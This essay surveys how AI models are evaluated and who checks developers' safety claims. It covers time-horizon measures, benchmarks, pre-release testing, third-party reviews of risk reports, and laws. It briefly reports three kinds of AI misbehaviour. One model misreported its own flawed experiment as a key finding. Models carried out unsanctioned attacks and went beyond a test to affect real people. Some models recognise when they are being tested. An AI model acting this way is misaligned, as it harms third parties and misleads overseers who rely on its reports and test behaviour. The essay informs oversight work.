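METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC Evals, has a scale with a more natural unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people with the right skills do a set of largely software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

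P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. This is the same curve that exam designers use, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so progress may have sped up, but the two measurements are hard to compare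 because the tasks changed.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half its attempts at 27-hour tasks, though people often take the figure to mean that the model can be left alone for that long. If *b* is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An employer who needs reliability should care about these shorter figures.

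METR's time horizons also depend on whose time it counts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A model with a horizon of several hours may therefore match a capable newcomer on several hours' work, while a colleague who knows the code would finish the same work much faster.

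The most serious objection is that, unlike most real assignments, the tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. METR itself mentions the growing difficulty of measurement in its title. Timing people on tasks that last days is slow and expensive, so estimates of the longest horizons tend to be based on the fewest tasks. I trust the direction of the trend far more than the exact figure of 27 hours, and neither is much evidence about work outside software.

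### Do scores predict useful work?

Epoch AI has tested its index against the work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of their regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, six models attempted 11 of these tasks, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

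A score of 65% was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. The average excludes a basic chart-making task that Epoch had dropped, which Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt.

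Results for newer models followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the top two on the index, met the employee standard. Those two scored about the same on the index, but on Epoch's work Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

This is good evidence that models with equal index scores can still differ, but the test is small. If scores on the 11 tasks typically varied by 20 points, each model's average would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the 17-point gap between the averages would be about two standard errors of the difference. Epoch's work is also unusual, so a law firm or a hospital might find the two models equal, or find the ranking reversed.

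A model with a high average score can also be unreliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants.

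Random errors alone explain part of that fall, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is the better guide for anyone who wants to automate a job with many steps, but it doesn't reveal a hidden inability. Models also score worse on these questions than they would on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

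About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Counting mugs takes a person a few seconds, so outside the kind of tasks METR uses, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Safety tests have an extra weakness, because some models can recognise that they are being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use.

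### New kinds of test, or better benchmarks?

Researchers disagree about whether to repair this kind of testing or replace it. Wallach and colleagues want to borrow social scientists' methods, but warn that tests designed for people should be adapted before they are given to AI models. A bar exam works for human candidates partly because people who can pass it usually have other skills a lawyer needs, but a model may pass without having those skills.

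*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) goes further, with a test built for machines. It calculates each item's difficulty from its complexity, in bits, and defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which the model gets half the items right. The Epoch index instead infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly models have done on it. The calculation uses a small language model as a reference, and even a model much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol could supply items that GPT-5.6 Sol would usually fail, which might postpone saturation. But the main results are based on 51 items and 12 models, and an employer couldn't tell from a score in bits whether a model can do the accounts.

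Epoch's benchmark team is betting that good benchmarks are still possible if their makers put in the work. Hong and colleagues blame the gap between scores and usefulness on benchmarks that compare models with earlier models instead of people, include only what is easy to grade, and can be trained for by companies. Their own test avoids the first two faults but takes far more work per task. Epoch also reviews other people's benchmarks. In the October batch, according to Mantell and Stewart, it verified one, judged three flawed, and couldn't judge four others because their makers had published too little information.

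## Who checks the companies' claims now?

Outsiders check much more than they did when Roose accused AI companies of grading their own homework. Independent groups run public benchmarks on most important new models, and several developers let outsiders test models before release. But this early testing still mostly requires the companies' permission. The main laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess their models or describe how they do it, but none requires every frontier developer to give a model to an independent tester before selling it.

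### Independent benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a non-profit, runs difficult benchmarks such as FrontierMath on new models and publishes the scores for free. Most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it also does commissioned work for AI companies.

Artificial Analysis is a business that runs its own tests on each model, combines the results into an Intelligence Index, and lists the model's price and speed alongside. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the podcast Latent Space in January 2026 that nobody can pay for a place on the public site. The company earns its income from subscriptions and private benchmarking, and its customers include AI companies. The founders also said they sometimes test through accounts that a developer wouldn't recognise, in case the developer gives known testers a better model than ordinary customers get.

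Together, the two groups do much of what Roose wanted from an AI version of Wirecutter. Someone who asks which chatbot writes better Python code can now look up scores that one organisation produced using the same method. The scores are less help to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, or to anyone who wants to know how a product behaves after a month of use. Some of the companies that Artificial Analysis ranks are also its clients. A commercial tie doesn't disqualify a reviewer, and Wirecutter itself earns commission when readers buy through its links, but Artificial Analysis's tie is closer.

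### OpenAI's o3 score

Epoch's independent test of OpenAI's o3 model produced a lower score than the company had announced. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath. According to BusinessGhana, he said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, for instance to reason for longer or to make several attempts. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch released its own results on 18 April 2025. The publicly available o3 scored about 10%.

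The 15-point gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% is too large to be luck. Epoch said OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. With those numbers, the gap is about four standard errors. The larger causes were probably differences in the model and the test setup. According to Dataconomy, the public o3 was "tuned for chat/product use" and ran with less computing power than the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch's 10%. So the 25% was probably genuine, but it came from a system that customers couldn't buy.

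Epoch AI had its own conflict of interest. It disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the material, The Decoder reported.

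The 10% score is weak evidence that OpenAI kept that promise. A model that had memorised the solutions should have done much better, but the public o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch's contract left it free to publish results for any model, and it published a figure that embarrassed its client.

### Testing before release

Public benchmarks can't show what a model would do without its safeguards, because customers never get that version. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, sometimes gets access to it. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI says it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In September, UK AISI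 reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. CAISI can also test models with downloadable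 weights without anyone's permission, as it did with China's DeepSeek in 2025.

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has no government backing, and its access varies a good deal between models. In June 2026, METR (2026) could query Claude Mythos 5 over the internet and received a small amount of extra information. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including the model's visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

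Outside testing carries risks. In one exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of the 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, and it described further changes to its security on 1 October. The incident gives companies a reason to hesitate before handing over unprotected models, though the institute could have prevented much of the harm by turning off internet access.

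### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company's safety case often depends on facts about its own staff, monitoring and training, which no test of a finished model can check. METR has therefore begun reviewing companies' safety arguments as well as their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

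Anthropic published its own 186-page risk report in August 2026. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

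That reassurance will weaken as models improve, and it was incomplete even then. In June, METR had been unable to bound the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful outsider who read all 186 public pages would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and says none of its conclusions changed.

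An earlier review reached a similar conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating research. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a small error that a public reader would have had little chance of spotting.

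In October Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved in and that the company can't veto their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic can still redact evidence, though, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

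The new access led to a public disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, so it didn't concede METR's point about the July models.

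### How independent are the evaluators?

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, amid doubts about the field's methods and independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

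The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about friendships. METR has published criticism that can't have pleased Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it. But METR can't make Anthropic delay a release, and nothing METR has published shows that it could keep its access if Anthropic wanted to end that access.

Money is a further difficulty. In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator that would work inside Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although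 it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture over the five years, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract. The more serious conflict of interest is that Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales.

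### Why companies limit access

Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are security and competition. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company gave a similar reason for the November redactions, saying they removed material that could speed up other developers. This reason isn't purely self-serving, because if faster AI progress is dangerous, so is publishing material that helps developers achieve it.

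Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can raise the whole industry's safety standards much more effectively from the frontier. On that view, a long wait for outside testers could reduce safety as well as sales, because a less careful rival might take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument against any test that takes time.

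Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, has given the fullest reply from the evaluators' side. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies would learn which of their rivals' safety methods work. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

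The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could keep its training methods secret and still publish how often its monitors miss bad behaviour. But the examples missing from its public risk report in August concerned monitoring, which is what Cotra wants outsiders to see.

### What the laws require

Roose's complaint that AI companies don't have to submit their products for testing is still largely true in the United States, but now only partly true in Europe.

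| Rules | Developer's own testing | Outside testing | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for the most powerful general-purpose models | Regulators may test; no outside test required before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories | Required of signatories, with exceptions | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their approach and a summary of results | They must state how far outsiders took part | $1 million per violation |
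| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers may do this themselves, but Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

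The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The code comes closer to what Roose asked for, because signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and not found one. The second exception may matter while qualified evaluators are scarce. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

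The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks that explains how they use third parties. For each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill that required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

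New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead relies on published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

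### American federal policy

The federal government used to require more of AI developers than it does now. In an October 2023 executive order, which Roose cited, President Joe Biden told agencies to develop testing guidelines. He also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government, though they didn't have to hand over the models themselves. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

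The Trump administration kept the government's AI testing body, but in June 2025 renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and directed it towards national security and standards. CAISI gets access to companies' models mainly through voluntary agreements. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order put the rules in California and New York at risk when no federal testing law existed to replace them.

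In 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is closer to Roose's proposal than the 2023 order was, because it involves outside scrutiny as well as reporting, but unlike the order it isn't compulsory. Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it not clearly better than passing nothing. In the same exchange Amodei cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 as proof of its commitment to safety.

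### What companies disclose

Because so little testing is compulsory, the public still relies heavily on what companies choose to publish, as Roose complained. Almost all leading developers report capability scores, but few report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. Its 2024 figures showed the same imbalance. The 2026 AI Index also reports that companies became less transparent in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies up to 100 points for disclosures about matters such as training data, computing power and a model's effects. Their average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

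Most of that fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2024 edition covered 14 developers and the 2025 edition 13, but only nine appeared in both. The five that left had averaged about 63 points in 2024. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 in 2025. Among the nine that stayed, the average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 18 overall.

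Even that 6-point drop may not reflect greater secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* revised the criteria and added new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points. The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The index counts only public disclosure, so a company gets no credit for what it shows METR or the UK institute in private.
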